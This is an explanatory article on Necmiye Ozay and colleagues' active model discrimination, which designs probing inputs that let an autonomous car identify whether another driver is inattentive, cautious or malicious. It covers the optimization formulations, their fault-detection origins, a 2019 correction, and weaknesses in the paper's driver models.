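# Necmiye Ozay's work on active model discrimination for intention-aware vehicles

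## Probing a system to learn which model it follows

Active model discrimination is a control engineering technique for finding out which of several mathematical models a system follows. The engineer chooses an input to the system so that the response is certain to fit only one of the models. Researchers first developed it to tell a failed component from a healthy one. Necmiye Ozay of the University of Michigan and her co-authors Yuhao Ding, Farshad Harirchi, Sze Zheng Yong and Emil Jacobsen extended the technique to systems that someone else is also acting on, and applied it to a car that must find out what another driver intends.

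One example from this work is an intersection. The ego car, whose controls the designer chooses, approaches on one road while a second car approaches on the other. The second driver may be inattentive and hold speed without noticing the ego car, cautious and brake to a stop, or malicious and try to match the ego car's motion so as to hit it. The ego car's sensors measure only the second car's speed. Suppose both cars are the same distance from the crossing and moving at the same speed, and the ego car keeps its speed. A malicious driver then has nothing to correct and holds a steady speed, just as an inattentive driver would. The two speed records can be identical, so a more accurate speed sensor would not help tell the drivers apart.

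If the ego car brakes a little, a malicious driver brakes too and an inattentive driver does not, so the two can be told apart. But if the ego car brakes too hard, a malicious driver who copies it to a standstill looks much like a cautious one. The ego car therefore has to brake by the right amount at the right time, and working out both requires a model of each kind of driver.

### The models and their inputs

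Ding, Harirchi and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles*, write each candidate behaviour as an affine model: a rule that gives the next state as a linear function of the present state and inputs, plus a constant. For model $i$ out of $N$ the equations are

$$x_i^{+} = f_i + A_i x_i + B_{u,i} u + B_{d,i} d_i + B_{w,i} w_i$$

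$$z_i = g_i + C_i x_i + D_{u,i} u + D_{d,i} d_i + D_{v,i} v_i$$

The superscript + marks the state one time step later, and every other signal belongs to the current step $k$. The state $x_i$ lists the quantities that determine what happens next, which at the intersection are the positions and speeds of both cars. The output $z_i$ is the sensor reading, here the second car's speed. The matrices and the constants $f_i$ and $g_i$ are fixed, and together they fully specify a hypothesis such as "this driver is malicious". In the inattentive model, the row of $A_i$ for the second car's speed only carries that speed over to the next step. In the malicious model, the same row also has terms for the ego car's position and speed, so the ego car's braking affects the second car's speed.

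Four kinds of signal enter the equations. The designer chooses the controlled input $u$, such as the ego car's acceleration, which is the same under every model because the designer does not know which model is true. Someone else, such as the other driver, sets the uncontrolled input $d_i$, and its range may differ between models. Process noise $w_i$ disturbs the motion, while measurement noise $v_i$ disturbs only the measurements.

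Linear inequalities bound all four signals and the initial state. For example, two inequalities keep the ego car's acceleration between −7.85 m/s² (braking at 0.8 g) and 3.97 m/s² (from standstill to 100 km/h in seven seconds). The framework uses no probabilities and treats every value within the bounds as possible, however unlikely it may seem.

Because two parties act on the same system, Ding and colleagues assign each constraint on the state to the party whose input must keep it satisfied, and they call this assignment responsibility. The controlled input is responsible for keeping the ego car's speed between 0 and 9 m/s, so that the car neither rolls backwards nor breaks the speed limit. The designer must satisfy this constraint under every model and for every allowed disturbance. The uncontrolled input is responsible for keeping the second car between 6 and 9 m/s when its driver is inattentive.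 The designer does not enforce this constraint and may assume it holds, so the designed input need not handle records in which an inattentive driver slows below 6 m/s.

In practice, noise differs from an uncontrolled input in having no responsibilities. In the group's study of heating fraud in a smart building, for example, the manager designs the controlled input, the weather is the noise, and a tenant who falsifies sensor readings supplies the uncontrolled input.

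A responsibility makes sense only if the party can meet it. Ding and colleagues therefore require models to be well-posed, meaning that from any allowed starting point, and whatever the ego car does, the other party has at least one permitted input that satisfies its constraints. A model that requires the second car to stop before the line would not be well-posed if the car could start three metres from the line at 9 m/s, because even braking at 0.8 g it needs about five metres to stop.

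### What a separating input guarantees

A separating input is a controlled input for which no output record within the assumed bounds can fit more than one model. In a simplified example with invented figures, an inattentive driver's speed changes by at most 0.2 m/s in one time step, whatever the ego car does. Another driver, the copier, changes speed by half the ego car's change, give or take 0.1 m/s. Each sensor reading is off by at most 0.05 m/s, so the difference between two readings is off by at most 0.1 m/s. The measured change in speed is therefore within 0.3 m/s of zero for the inattentive driver, and within 0.2 m/s of half the ego car's change for the copier.

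If the ego car holds its speed, the inattentive driver could produce any record the copier can. If it slows by 0.8 m/s, the copier's range is −0.6 to −0.2 m/s, which still overlaps the inattentive driver's range of −0.3 to 0.3 m/s. Some records would now identify the driver, but the designer cannot count on getting one. If the ego car slows by more than 1 m/s, the ranges no longer overlap, and any record identifies the driver. Slowing by 5 m/s would also work, but it would be harder on the passengers and anyone following behind.

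For full models the comparison runs over a horizon of $T$ time steps, the period in which the ego car applies the input and the sensors collect the outputs. Ding and colleagues require, for every pair of models $i$ and $j$ and for all allowed initial states, uncontrolled inputs and noise, that

$$\text{there is a time step } k' \in \{0,\dots,T\} \text{ with } |z_i(k') - z_j(k')| \ge \varepsilon.$$

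Three drivers make three pairs, and $N$ models make $N(N-1)/2$. The condition covers every combination of starting states and noise, including those that differ between the two models in a pair. The separation threshold $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference required between the outputs of any two models at some time step. It can be as small as the computer's numerical precision, or larger if the designer wants a clearer gap. Among the inputs that meet the condition, the designer wants the one that minimizes an objective such as fuel use or the harshness of the braking. The group finds it by solving a mixed-integer linear program (an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some choices are discrete).

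The separating input guarantees that if the true behaviour lies within one of the models, including its bounds, the record over the horizon fits that model and no other. An observer can therefore identify the model by testing the record against each one, a procedure called model invalidation. This test needs no extra allowance for noise, because each model's set of possible records already includes everything its noise could produce, and the input keeps these sets apart. In the reduced example, the sensor error widened both ranges before they were compared. The guarantee does not cover a driver whom none of the models describes, or a sensor noisier than the designer assumed.

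### Watching and probing

In *Active Model Discrimination with Applications to Fraud Detection in Smart Buildings*, Harirchi, Yong and colleagues (2017) divide the methods for telling models apart into passive and active ones. Passive discrimination has to succeed whatever input the system receives, while active discrimination finds one input that makes it succeed. The passive guarantee, which they call "stronger", is possible only for systems with particular properties, whereas the "weaker" active guarantee is available much more widely. At the intersection, holding a steady speed is an uninformative input, which is enough to rule out any passive guarantee, but an informative input may still exist. Harirchi and Ozay had worked on the passive problem in 2015 and 2016, computing how long a record must be before a fault is certain to show in it.

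In 2016, Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan had already estimated drivers' intentions by having an autonomous car apply various inputs and observing how people reacted. Most planners of this kind, including the newer ones, use probabilities. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) illustrates a lane merge in which the autonomous car uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the human driver's possible intentions. The first probing manoeuvre makes an aggressive intention seem more likely, but after further probing the driver yields and a cooperative intention becomes the most probable. The probing is also meant to persuade the driver to yield, so it may change the intention it measures. Ozay's group instead assumes that the driver follows one model for the whole horizon.

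*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compares planning with and without probing in simulated merges. Without probing, predictions of the other cars' intentions stayed ambiguous, while assertive trajectories made them much sharper. In one illustrated run with an uncooperative car approaching an on-ramp, two comparison planners relied on the car to yield and collided with it, while the probing planner completed the merge. This qualitative example gives no failure rate, but it does show that both traditions have the same need for probing. A probabilistic planner can act on partial evidence, at some risk of being wrong on a given merge. A separating input removes that risk as long as the bounds hold, but someone has to justify the bounds.

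### Origins in fault detection

The underlying question goes back to Grewal and Glover (1976), who asked in *Identifiability of linear and nonlinear dynamical systems* when an engineer can recover a system's parameters from its inputs and outputs. Their answer depended on whether outputs obtained with different parameter values can be told apart, a property they named output distinguishability. Harirchi and colleagues interpret this property as the existence of an input that distinguishes the trajectories from all admissible initial conditions. Even when such an input is known to exist, an engineer still has to find one gentle enough to use.

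Engineers who study failures had a strong reason to design the input, because a good controller compensates for disturbances and so tends to hide failures from a passive monitor, as Campbell and Nikoukhah point out in *Software for Auxiliary Signal Design* (2004). They credit Zhang with first adding test signals to a system to detect failures. Their "proper auxiliary signal" is a separating input for two models, one healthy and one failed, so no input-output record produced with that signal is consistent with both. They observe that unreasonably large signals are often proper but useless in practice, so they look for a small signal over a short test period.

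One of Campbell and Nikoukhah's examples is a vehicle suspension whose length sensor may have failed and be returning only noise. The test signal is a slight variation of the torque on the wheel. They ran ten simulations with a noise bound ten times the one they had designed for, and the test gave the right answer every time, though they note that random white noise is far from the worst case. Their noise model limits the total energy of the noise over the test, while Ozay's group limits its value at each time step. Their paper *Auxiliary Signal Design in Uncertain Systems with Known Inputs* went on to include prior information about the initial state, which was also the theme of their 2006 *Automatica* article.

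Separating inputs were at first hard to compute. When the bounds are linear inequalities, the possible records of a linear model form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Massa and Paulson recount in *Optimal Input Design for Guaranteed Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* that early work found the separating inputs by projecting a high-dimensional polytope onto a smaller space, which is slow and can become numerically unstable. In *Input Design for Guaranteed Fault Diagnosis Using Zonotopes*, Scott, Findeisen and colleagues (2014) used zonotopes, symmetric polytopes described by a centre and a list of directions. Adding two zonotopes only requires adding their centres and joining their lists, so following the uncertainty through many time steps takes little computation. In a linear model the input shifts only the centre of each set, so the task is to push the centres far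 enough apart. Scott and colleagues showed that choosing the least harmful input that does this is equivalent to a mixed-integer quadratic program, which existing solvers can handle efficiently. The software library *ZETA* (2025) includes a zonotope method that designs an input to separate the outputs of several linear models.

Harirchi and colleagues object that general polytopes are not zonotopes, and that approximating one by the other sacrifices optimality. Their method uses the linear inequalities directly and includes the equations of motion as constraints in the optimization problem, so it never computes the sets of reachable states explicitly. The larger change is that Ozay's group added inputs controlled by other agents and gave those agents responsibilities, whereas the unknown signals in the failure-detection setting were only disturbances. A designer can therefore assume that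 the other driver follows certain rules without assuming how. If the designer treated the other driver as noise, the probing input would also have to distinguish the models under behaviour that those rules exclude, so it would be harsher than necessary or might not exist.

Jacobsen, then in the mathematics department of KTH in Stockholm, was first author of a February 2017 preprint on intention estimation for autonomous vehicles. The preprint left out noise and assumed that the designed input does not affect the constraints for which the other agent is responsible. The smart-building paper, which Harirchi and colleagues presented at the IFAC World Congress later in 2017, added noise and dropped the assumption, but its solutions were no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Ding and colleagues restored optimality in the paper on intention-aware vehicles, published in 2018 at ICCPS, a conference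 on cyber-physical systems. Ding, Harirchi and Yong, who was at Arizona State University, contributed equally to it, and the Toyota Research Institute joined NASA and the US defence research agency DARPA in funding it. A corrected preprint followed in January 2019.

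## Computing a separating input

The separation condition covers infinitely many combinations of starting states, noise and actions by the other driver, so no computer can check them one at a time. In their corrected preprint of January 2019, Ding and colleagues turn the condition into a finite optimization problem that commercial solvers can handle. The objective value of the resulting input depends heavily on when the two models have to differ.

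### The order of the quantifiers

The exact formulation uses the separation condition itself, which requires the outputs of each pair of models to differ by at least $\varepsilon$ at some time step for every combination of uncertain values. That step may change from one combination to another. The conservative formulation requires the same step for every combination, though different pairs of models may use different steps. Any input that satisfies the conservative condition also satisfies the exact one, but the reverse does not hold. The minimum objective value is therefore at least as high under the conservative formulation, and sometimes only the exact formulation has a solution.

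The following example uses invented figures and does not come from the papers. A sensor on the ego car measures another car's speed without error at steps 0 and 1. The other car's initial speed can be anywhere in an interval 1 m/s wide. Between the two steps, the ego car speeds up by $u$ m/s. Over the same period, the other car's speed changes by $d$ if its driver is inattentive and by $d - 0.5u$ if its driver is cautious, where $d$ can be anything between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s. The designer wants the smallest $u$ that separates the two drivers with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ m/s.

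Let $s$ be the inattentive driver's initial speed minus the cautious driver's, and let $e$ be the difference between their values of $d$. Then $s$ lies between −1 and 1, and $e$ between −0.2 and 0.2. The gaps between the two drivers' speed readings are

$$|s| \ \text{ at step 0}, \qquad |s + e + 0.5u| \ \text{ at step 1}.$$

The conservative formulation requires choosing one of these steps. Step 0 cannot work because both drivers may start at the same speed, and the input comes too late to change that. At step 1, the worst case is $s = -1$ and $e = -0.2$, which leaves a gap of $0.5u - 1.2$. This gap must be at least 0.25, so $u$ must be at least 2.9.

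The exact formulation can use both steps. If the initial speeds differ by 0.25 or more, the reading at step 0 already separates the drivers. Step 1 only has to handle the remaining cases, where $s > -0.25$. The gap there exceeds $0.5u - 0.25 - 0.2$, and requiring this bound to be at least 0.25 gives $u = 1.4$.

With $u = 1.4$, a cautious driver who starts 0.7 m/s faster than an inattentive one can end at the same speed, so the reading at step 1 alone would not distinguish them, but their readings at step 0 differ by 0.7 m/s. The conservative formulation does not use the step 0 reading, so its input must be large enough to offset the whole spread of initial speeds. If the interval were 3 m/s wide, the conservative formulation would need $u = 6.9$, while the exact formulation would still need only 1.4.

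The same difference arises in newer work on nonlinear systems. In *Safe, Real-Time Active Model Discrimination and Fault Diagnosis for Nonlinear Systems*, Ni, Ornik and colleagues (2026) require each pair of models to separate at one fixed time, which is the conservative order. They then add a refinement that, after each reading, follows only the states whose outputs fall where two models overlap, much as the example above sets aside initial speeds that differ by 0.25 or more. They tested it on a simulated fighter jet with 11 candidate models (55 pairs), one healthy and ten with a dead control surface. Without the refinement, four pairs still overlapped after five seconds. With it, only one pair overlapped after the first second and none after the fifth.

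Computing that input took about 45 milliseconds. For comparison, Ni and colleagues ran a mixed-integer program that could plan only one step. It took 301 seconds and found no separating input. Their own method is fast partly because it encloses the outputs in boxes and follows a gradient to a local optimum. It minimizes the overlap between models rather than the size of the input that separates them.

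### An inner and an outer problem

For the exact formulation, Ding and colleagues split the task in two. The inner problem takes an input and a pair of models, and finds the uncertain values that make the two output records as alike as possible. It minimizes $\delta$, the largest gap between the records at any time step and in any output. If even this minimum, $\delta^*(u)$, is at least $\varepsilon$, then every combination of uncertain values produces a sufficient gap somewhere in the record. The outer problem looks for the cheapest input that achieves this for every pair:

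$$\min_u J(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^*_{ij}(u) \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pair } i,j,$$

together with the limits on the input and the constraints for which the ego car is responsible. $J$ is the cost.

In the two-driver example, the difference is hardest to detect when $e = -0.2$ and the remaining $0.5u - 0.2$ is split equally between the two readings. The inner problem therefore gives $\delta^*(u) = 0.25u - 0.1$ over the relevant range of inputs, and the outer problem gives $u = 1.4$, where $\delta^*$ reaches 0.25.

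Ding and colleagues replace the inner problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, because standard solvers do not accept an optimization problem as a constraint inside another one. For a linear problem like this one, a candidate solution satisfies these conditions exactly when it is optimal. Adding the inner unknowns to the outer problem without these conditions would let the solver meet the constraint by choosing uncertain values that make the gap large.

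The KKT conditions give each inequality a multiplier, a weight that is zero or positive. In the example, three inequalities hold with equality at the worst case: $-s \le \delta$, $\ s + e + 0.5u \le \delta$ and $-e \le 0.2$. Each has a multiplier of ½, and all the others have zero. Adding half of each inequality cancels $s$ and $e$ and leaves

$$0.25u \le \delta + 0.1.$$

The multipliers thus prove that no choice of uncertain values can push the gap below $0.25u - 0.1$.

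One of the KKT conditions is not linear. It requires that, for every inequality, either the multiplier or the slack (the difference between the two sides) is zero, so their product must be zero. Ding and colleagues express this as a special ordered set of degree 1 (SOS-1), a list of variables of which at most one may be nonzero. Solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX accept these sets directly and search through the two possibilities for each. If the objective is linear, the rest of the problem is too, and the result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). The group also tried the usual alternative, a 0-or-1 variable multiplied by a very large constant, but it led to "unsurmountable numerical issues".

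For the ego car's own constraints, such as its speed limit, the method searches for weights on the known bounds so that their weighted sum proves the constraint. For example, if noise can add at most 0.003 m/s to the ego car's speed at each of four steps, adding the four bounds proves that noise adds at most 0.012 m/s in total, so the designer can plan to stay that far below the limit. The weights are additional unknowns in the program. The conservative formulation also uses such weights for the separation condition, and its yes-or-no variables select the time step, the output and the sign of the gap for each pair.

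### What the cost favours

Ding and colleagues use three norms as objectives to minimize when choosing an input sequence. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. It favours few nonzero inputs, because the sum is smallest when the effort goes into the steps where it separates the models best. The infinity norm is the largest absolute value, so it favours a low peak, which the group associates with comfort. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of squares. It tends to spread the effort because it penalizes large inputs more than small ones, and the group uses it to represent fuel consumption and smooth driving.

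Designers can also combine costs, for instance by adding a penalty on the largest change between consecutive inputs. A quadratic cost turns the MILP into a mixed-integer quadratic program, which usually takes longer to solve. The *ZETA* library offers both linear and quadratic programs for its zonotope method.

### Fewer pairs to separate

The number of constraints is proportional to the number of model pairs, $N(N-1)/2$, so it grows quadratically with the number of models. Going from 5 models to 10, for example, raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Ding and colleagues write that the number of constraints grows "factorially", which overstates the growth. Solution time can rise much faster than the size of the program, since each either-or constraint may double the number of cases to search. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) describes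 the complexity of a related zonotope method as exponential in the system's dimension, the number of faults and the length of the input.

Before solving the main program, Ding and colleagues remove the pairs that every allowed input separates, an idea they took from Scott and colleagues. For each pair, they search for an allowed input that would leave $\delta^*$ below $\varepsilon$. If there is none, the main program can leave the pair out without changing the optimum.

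### A test with five models

To compare the formulations, Ding and colleagues set up five models, each with two states and two outputs. Models 2 and 3 each change one coefficient in model 1's dynamics. In model 4 the controlled input has no effect, as if an actuator had failed, and in model 5 the second sensor returns only noise. The horizon is $T = 2$, the threshold is $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the controlled input can range from −2 to 2.

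| Cost function | Exact: cost | Exact: time | Exact with pair elimination: time | Conservative: cost | Conservative: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 0.074 | 75.28 s | 36.51 s | 1.359 | 1.55 s |
| Infinity norm | 0.074 | 181.87 s | 76.70 s | 0.975 | 1.57 s |
| 2-norm | 0.00548 | 771.19 s | 88.97 s | 1.047 | 1.22 s |

The conservative input has a 1-norm 18 times as large as the exact one, but the solver finds it almost 50 times faster. The exact program is slower mainly because it needs an either-or constraint for every bound on every uncertain quantity, while the conservative program needs them only for the outputs. For this test, the paper's formulas give 400 such constraints for the exact program and 80 for the conservative one.

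Pair elimination removed model 5, and with it four of the ten pairs, because its dead sensor reads at most 0.01 at step 0. The second state starts between 1 and 2, so a working sensor reads at least 0.99 at that step.

The objective value of 0.074 can be checked by hand with models 1 and 4, as in the two-driver example. Measurement noise of ±0.01 can hide a difference of 0.02 between two readings, so the initial states may differ by up to 0.03 before the gap at step 0 exceeds the threshold. The first state at step 1 then differs by 0.6 of the initial difference in the first state plus 0.2 of that in the second, which makes 0.024. Process noise and measurement noise can each hide another 0.02. Adding the threshold of 0.01 gives 0.074, the size of a single pulse at the first step. The exact 2-norm entry must be a squared value, because a 2-norm can never be smaller than the infinity norm and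 0.074² is 0.00548.

When Ding and colleagues limited the input to ±0.5, the exact formulation still gave the same solution, but the conservative one had none. The table implies this, since the conservative formulation requires a peak input of at least 0.975. They consider the exact formulation's longer computing time acceptable because the designer solves the problem in advance, and they keep the conservative version for cases where time or computing power is limited.

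### When the input changes someone else's limits

The MILP for the exact formulation depends on the same assumption as the group's February 2017 preprint, that the controlled input does not affect the other party's constraints. Ding and colleagues wrote in the 2018 conference version that no such assumption was necessary, but that version also contains an example that violates it. In the example, a malicious driver who copies the ego car must keep a speed between 0 and 10 m/s. When the ego car brakes, it changes what the driver has to do to stay within those limits, so the designer's choice of input alters the set of actions that the design has to withstand.

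In the mathematics, the uncertain values $\bar{x}$ satisfy inequalities of the form

$$\Phi\,\bar{x} \le \psi(u),$$

where the matrix $\Phi$ is fixed and the bounds $\psi$ now depend on the input. The weights that prove the ego car's constraints multiply these bounds. Both the weights and the input are unknown, so their products make the program nonlinear and much harder to solve.

Harirchi and colleagues had met the same difficulty in 2017 with the conservative formulation, and addressed it by solving a sequence of restricted problems. They first replaced each bound in $\psi(u)$ with the largest value it takes for any allowed input. This gives the other party more freedom than it has, so an input that separates the models under the looser bounds also separates them under the true ones. Because the bounds are now constants, the problem is an MILP again.

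The solution of this first problem has cost $\rho_0$, so Harirchi and colleagues recompute the largest bounds over only the inputs with cost at most $\rho_0$. They then solve the problem again with the new bounds, which are at least as tight as the old ones. The previous input is still a valid solution, so the cost cannot rise. They repeat this until the improvement drops below a chosen tolerance. Every input found this way separates the models, but the last one may not have the lowest possible cost.

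They tested the procedure on a building with four rooms and two boilers, where a controller keeps the rooms at about 21 °C while the outside temperature is between 8 and 12 °C. The three candidate models are normal operation, a valve stuck partway open, and fraud. In the fraud model, the tenant of Room 1 wants 24 to 26 °C without paying for it, and falsifies the room's temperature reading so that the controller supplies more heat. A stuck valve can produce similar readings, and the building manager wants to be sure of fraud before accusing anyone.

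The stuck valve halves the heat transfer between Room 1 and its heating water, and its uncertain position enters the model as noise. The tenant, through the falsified reading, is responsible for keeping Room 1 between 24 and 26 °C. Extra heat from either boiler reaches Room 1, so the manager's test signal affects the tenant's constraint. The problem therefore needs the sequence of restrictions.

The manager may raise or lower the boilers' core temperatures by up to 30 °C. In the sample runs, a stuck valve and a tenant's fraud looked alike without a separating input. With one, the room with the stuck valve left the 24 to 26 °C band, where a cheating tenant would have kept it. Because the tenant aims to keep the room in that band, the fraud can be detected even though the model allows the false reading to be off by as much as 200 °C.

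For each of the three norms, the cost settled within 20 rounds. Greater uncertainty about the outside temperature raised the cost of the input. The method also found separating inputs that only cooled the building, though heating had a lower cost. Harirchi and colleagues had no lower bound on the optimal cost, so they could not say how far their solutions were above it, and they left that for later work.

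Shen, Niu and Yong (2022), in *Tractable model discrimination for safety–critical systems with disjunctive and coupled constraints*, removed the need for the sequence of restrictions. They applied KKT conditions to the ego car's own constraints as well as to the separation condition. This turns the difficult products into either-or choices that a solver can handle, and the result is exact. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with two possible intentions, their program took about 38 seconds, compared with 53 to 55 seconds for the sequence, and reached the same objective value.

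The two methods differed more when Shen and colleagues increased the uncertainty about the other driver's acceleration from ±0.147 to ±0.210 m/s². The sequence of restrictions found no solution, while the direct method still solved the problem in about 38 seconds. The sequence can fail this way because its first problem gives the other driver the most freedom, and if that problem has no solution, the later problems have nothing to improve. With a third intention and a horizon of eight steps, the sequence failed again at its first problem. The direct method found a separating input, but after two days on a 1.3 GHz dual-core computer it had still not found the optimal one.

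## Identifying a driver's intention at an intersection and in a lane change

Ding and colleagues tried the method on two simulated scenarios, an intersection and a highway lane change. A user writes a model for each kind of driver, computes the separating input in advance, has the ego car apply it, and then tests each model against the recorded response. In both scenarios a time step lasts 0.3 s and the separation threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 m/s. The ego car measures only the other car's speed, with an error of at most 0.01 m/s.

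### The driver models

Each model is a rule for the other car's acceleration. Following earlier work on human pilots, Ding and colleagues treated the driver as a proportional-derivative controller, which reacts in proportion to differences in position and speed. They tuned the gains (the multipliers in the rules) by hand.

| Driver | Acceleration at the intersection (m/s²) | Acceleration in the lane change (m/s²) |
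|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | $d$ | $d$ |
| Cautious | $-1.5y - 4.75v_y + d$ | $-0.9(v_e - v_o) - 2.5(2 - q) - 8.9s + d$ |
| Malicious | $(x - y) + 3.5(v_x - v_y) + d$ | $1.1(v_e - v_o) + 2(2 - q) + 8.7s + d$ |

The uncontrolled input $d$ accounts for differences between drivers of the same kind. For an inattentive driver, it lies between −0.785 and 0.397 m/s², a tenth of the ego car's acceleration range. The limits are half as large for the other two kinds of driver.

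In the intersection scenario, $x$ and $v_x$ are the ego car's position and speed, and $y$ and $v_y$ are the other car's. Both cars start 15 to 18 m from the crossing at 6 to 9 m/s. The cautious rule has no term for the ego car, so a cautious driver brakes for the crossing whatever the ego car does. If the two cars are equally far from the crossing and the ego car is 1 m/s slower, the malicious driver brakes at 3.5 m/s².

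In the lane change, $v_e$ and $v_o$ are the two cars' speeds along the road. Both speeds start between 30 and 32 m/s, and the cars start 7 to 12 m apart. The ego car can accelerate, brake, or nudge towards the other lane at a sideways speed $s$ of up to 0.35 m/s. Its sideways position $q$, in metres, starts between 1.1 and 1.8 and decreases as the car moves towards that lane. A nudge at the maximum sideways speed makes a cautious driver brake by an extra 3.1 m/s² and a malicious one accelerate by an extra 3.0 m/s², while an inattentive driver does not react.

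### The computed inputs

Ding and colleagues computed the inputs offline with the solver Gurobi on a 3.1 GHz computer, using both the exact and the conservative formulation.

| Scenario | Cost function | Exact: cost | Exact: time | Conservative: cost | Conservative: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 1-norm | 3.374 | 24.89 s | 13.108 | 2.75 s |
| Intersection | 2-norm | 3.053 | over 5,000 s | 9.271 | 2.84 s |
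| Intersection | Infinity norm | 1.804 | 99.75 s | 6.556 | 3.40 s |
| Lane change | 1-norm | 0.914 | 138.77 s | 2.645 | 3.21 s |
| Lane change | 2-norm | 0.523 | 3,435.31 s | 1.153 | 3.09 s |
| Lane change | Infinity norm | 0.306 | 140.22 s | 0.551 | 2.72 s |

At the intersection, both formulations make the ego car brake. The exact formulation's input peaks at 1.804 m/s², less than a quarter of the car's braking limit of 7.85 m/s². The conservative formulation's input peaks at 6.556 m/s², close to an emergency stop. Its three objective values are consistent with two time steps of braking at about that rate, which would slow the car by 3.9 m/s from a starting speed that may be only 6 m/s.

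In the lane change, the conservative input moves the car sideways at the maximum permitted speed for the whole horizon, which Ding and colleagues call "very aggressive and dangerous". The exact input moves the car sideways more slowly and for less time. The maximum sideways speed is about 10 cm per time step, so the danger comes from sustaining it.

The exact formulation is again far slower, especially with the 2-norm, which rules out recomputing the input as the cars approach each other.

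### The 2019 correction

The exact intersection results above replace lower ones from the 2018 conference version. In that version, Ding and colleagues put the ego car's own limits, such as its top speed, inside the inner problem, the search for the worst case. That search therefore skipped every case in which the input would push the ego car past a limit. The input did not have to separate the drivers in those cases, and nothing else in the program kept the ego car within its limits.

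The mistake mattered at the intersection because the ego car may start at 9 m/s, which is also its top speed. The exact input in the conference version only accelerated the car, with a peak of 1.208 m/s². One time step at that rate adds 0.36 m/s, so a car that starts above 8.64 m/s exceeds its top speed, and the old program left out those starting speeds.

Qiang Shen of Arizona State University found the omission and helped to correct the paper and its simulations. The corrected program of January 2019 requires the ego car to stay within its limits from every allowed starting state. Because the car may start at 9 m/s, its upper limit, no input may leave it faster than it began, so an input that only accelerates is ruled out. The new exact input brakes instead, and its peak is about 50% larger than the old one's. The 1-norm cost rose from 2.964 to 3.374 and the 2-norm cost from 2.416 to 3.053.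 The conservative results did not change. The three lane-change costs also stayed the same, probably because the ego car starts that manoeuvre well within its speed limits of 27 and 35 m/s.

The correction also restored the assumption that the ego car's input does not affect the other driver's constraints. Both case studies satisfy it, because the only such constraint is the inattentive driver's speed range at the intersection, and that driver does not react to the ego car. The corrected version omits the optimal peak of 1.208 m/s² that the conference version reported for the variant with a speed limit on the malicious driver.

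### Testing the models against a record

Once the ego car has applied the input, model invalidation identifies the driver's intention. For each model, a computer searches for a starting state, noise and uncontrolled input that lie within the bounds and reproduce the recorded speeds. If it finds none, it rules that model out; otherwise, the model remains possible.

Harirchi and Ozay (2016) proved in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that, for a broad class of systems, the search fails if and only if the model could not have produced the record. These systems can switch between several affine models without the observer seeing the switch, and the models' coefficients can vary within bounds. The search is then an MILP, with yes-or-no variables that select the active model at each step. The driver models never switch and have fixed coefficients, so each search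 is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

In an example that does not come from the papers, the ego car brakes steadily at 1.8 m/s², and four successive readings of the other car's speed are 8.00, 7.46, 6.92 and 6.38 m/s.

- **Inattentive:** this driver loses at most 0.24 m/s per step, and sensor error can add only 0.02 m/s to the measured change. The record shows losses of 0.54 m/s, so it rules the model out.
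- **Cautious:** a cautious driver who starts at 8 m/s has slowed to 4.8 m/s or less by the second reading, so the record rules this model out too.
- **Malicious:** suppose both cars start at 8 m/s, with the ego car 1.8 m farther from the crossing. The rule then gives a deceleration of 1.8 m/s². The speeds stay equal and the gap stays the same, so the rule gives the same value at every step and reproduces the record.

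Only the malicious model remains, so the ego car concludes that the driver is malicious.

Harirchi and Ozay also studied when an observer does not need a designed input. They call a fault $T$-detectable if the normal model and the fault model can never produce the same record of $T$ readings, whatever the input. A solver checks this by searching for a record that both models can produce. If none exists, the property holds for $T$ readings and for every longer record. The observer then needs to test only the latest $T$ readings, rather than a record that keeps growing, because a permanent fault is certain to raise an alarm within $T$ steps of its start.

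To find the smallest $T$, they start at $T = 1$ and increase it until they find no shared record. The procedure may never end, since some faults have no finite $T$, and proving that a fault has none is a "notoriously hard problem".

At the intersection, a cautious driver is moving at no more than about 5.6 m/s after one step and an inattentive one at no less than 6 m/s, so two readings are always enough to tell them apart without probing. But a malicious driver and an inattentive one can produce matching records for as long as the ego car holds its speed, so no $T$ is large enough to guarantee telling them apart without probing. The ego car therefore needs its probing input only to tell the malicious driver from the others.

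### When a real driver does not fit

The procedure correctly identified one cautious, one malicious and one inattentive driver in an animation of the intersection. These simulated drivers followed the rules in the table, so this tested the computation but not whether people drive that way.

The cautious rule describes human driving poorly. The paper places the crossing at position zero, and position increases as a car moves forward, so an approaching car should have a negative position. But the paper lists starting positions of 15 to 18 m. With these positions and speeds of 6 to 9 m/s, the rule gives accelerations between −51 and −69.75 m/s², which are at least six times the ego car's braking limit and would have the car travelling backwards after one step.

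If the positions are counted as negative, the range is −1.5 to −20.25 m/s². That is more plausible, but the rule still requires braking harder than 7.85 m/s² for about 70 percent of the combinations of starting position and speed. A driver 15 m from the crossing at 9 m/s needs to brake at only 2.7 m/s² to stop in time, while the rule gives 20.25 m/s².

The malicious rule uses only differences between the two cars, so the sign convention does not affect it. But its starting accelerations still range from −13.5 to 13.5 m/s², while the ego car can accelerate forwards at no more than 3.97 m/s². Neither rule limits the other car's acceleration to what an engine and brakes can produce.

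These defects can lead to a wrong identification. Suppose a careful driver is 17.8 m from the crossing at 8 m/s and brakes gently at 1.8 m/s² to stop at the line. The speed readings are 8.00, 7.46, 6.92 and 6.38 m/s, the same as in the example above, so the ego car would classify this driver as malicious. The user would see one surviving model, just as after a correct identification, and would have no sign of the mistake.

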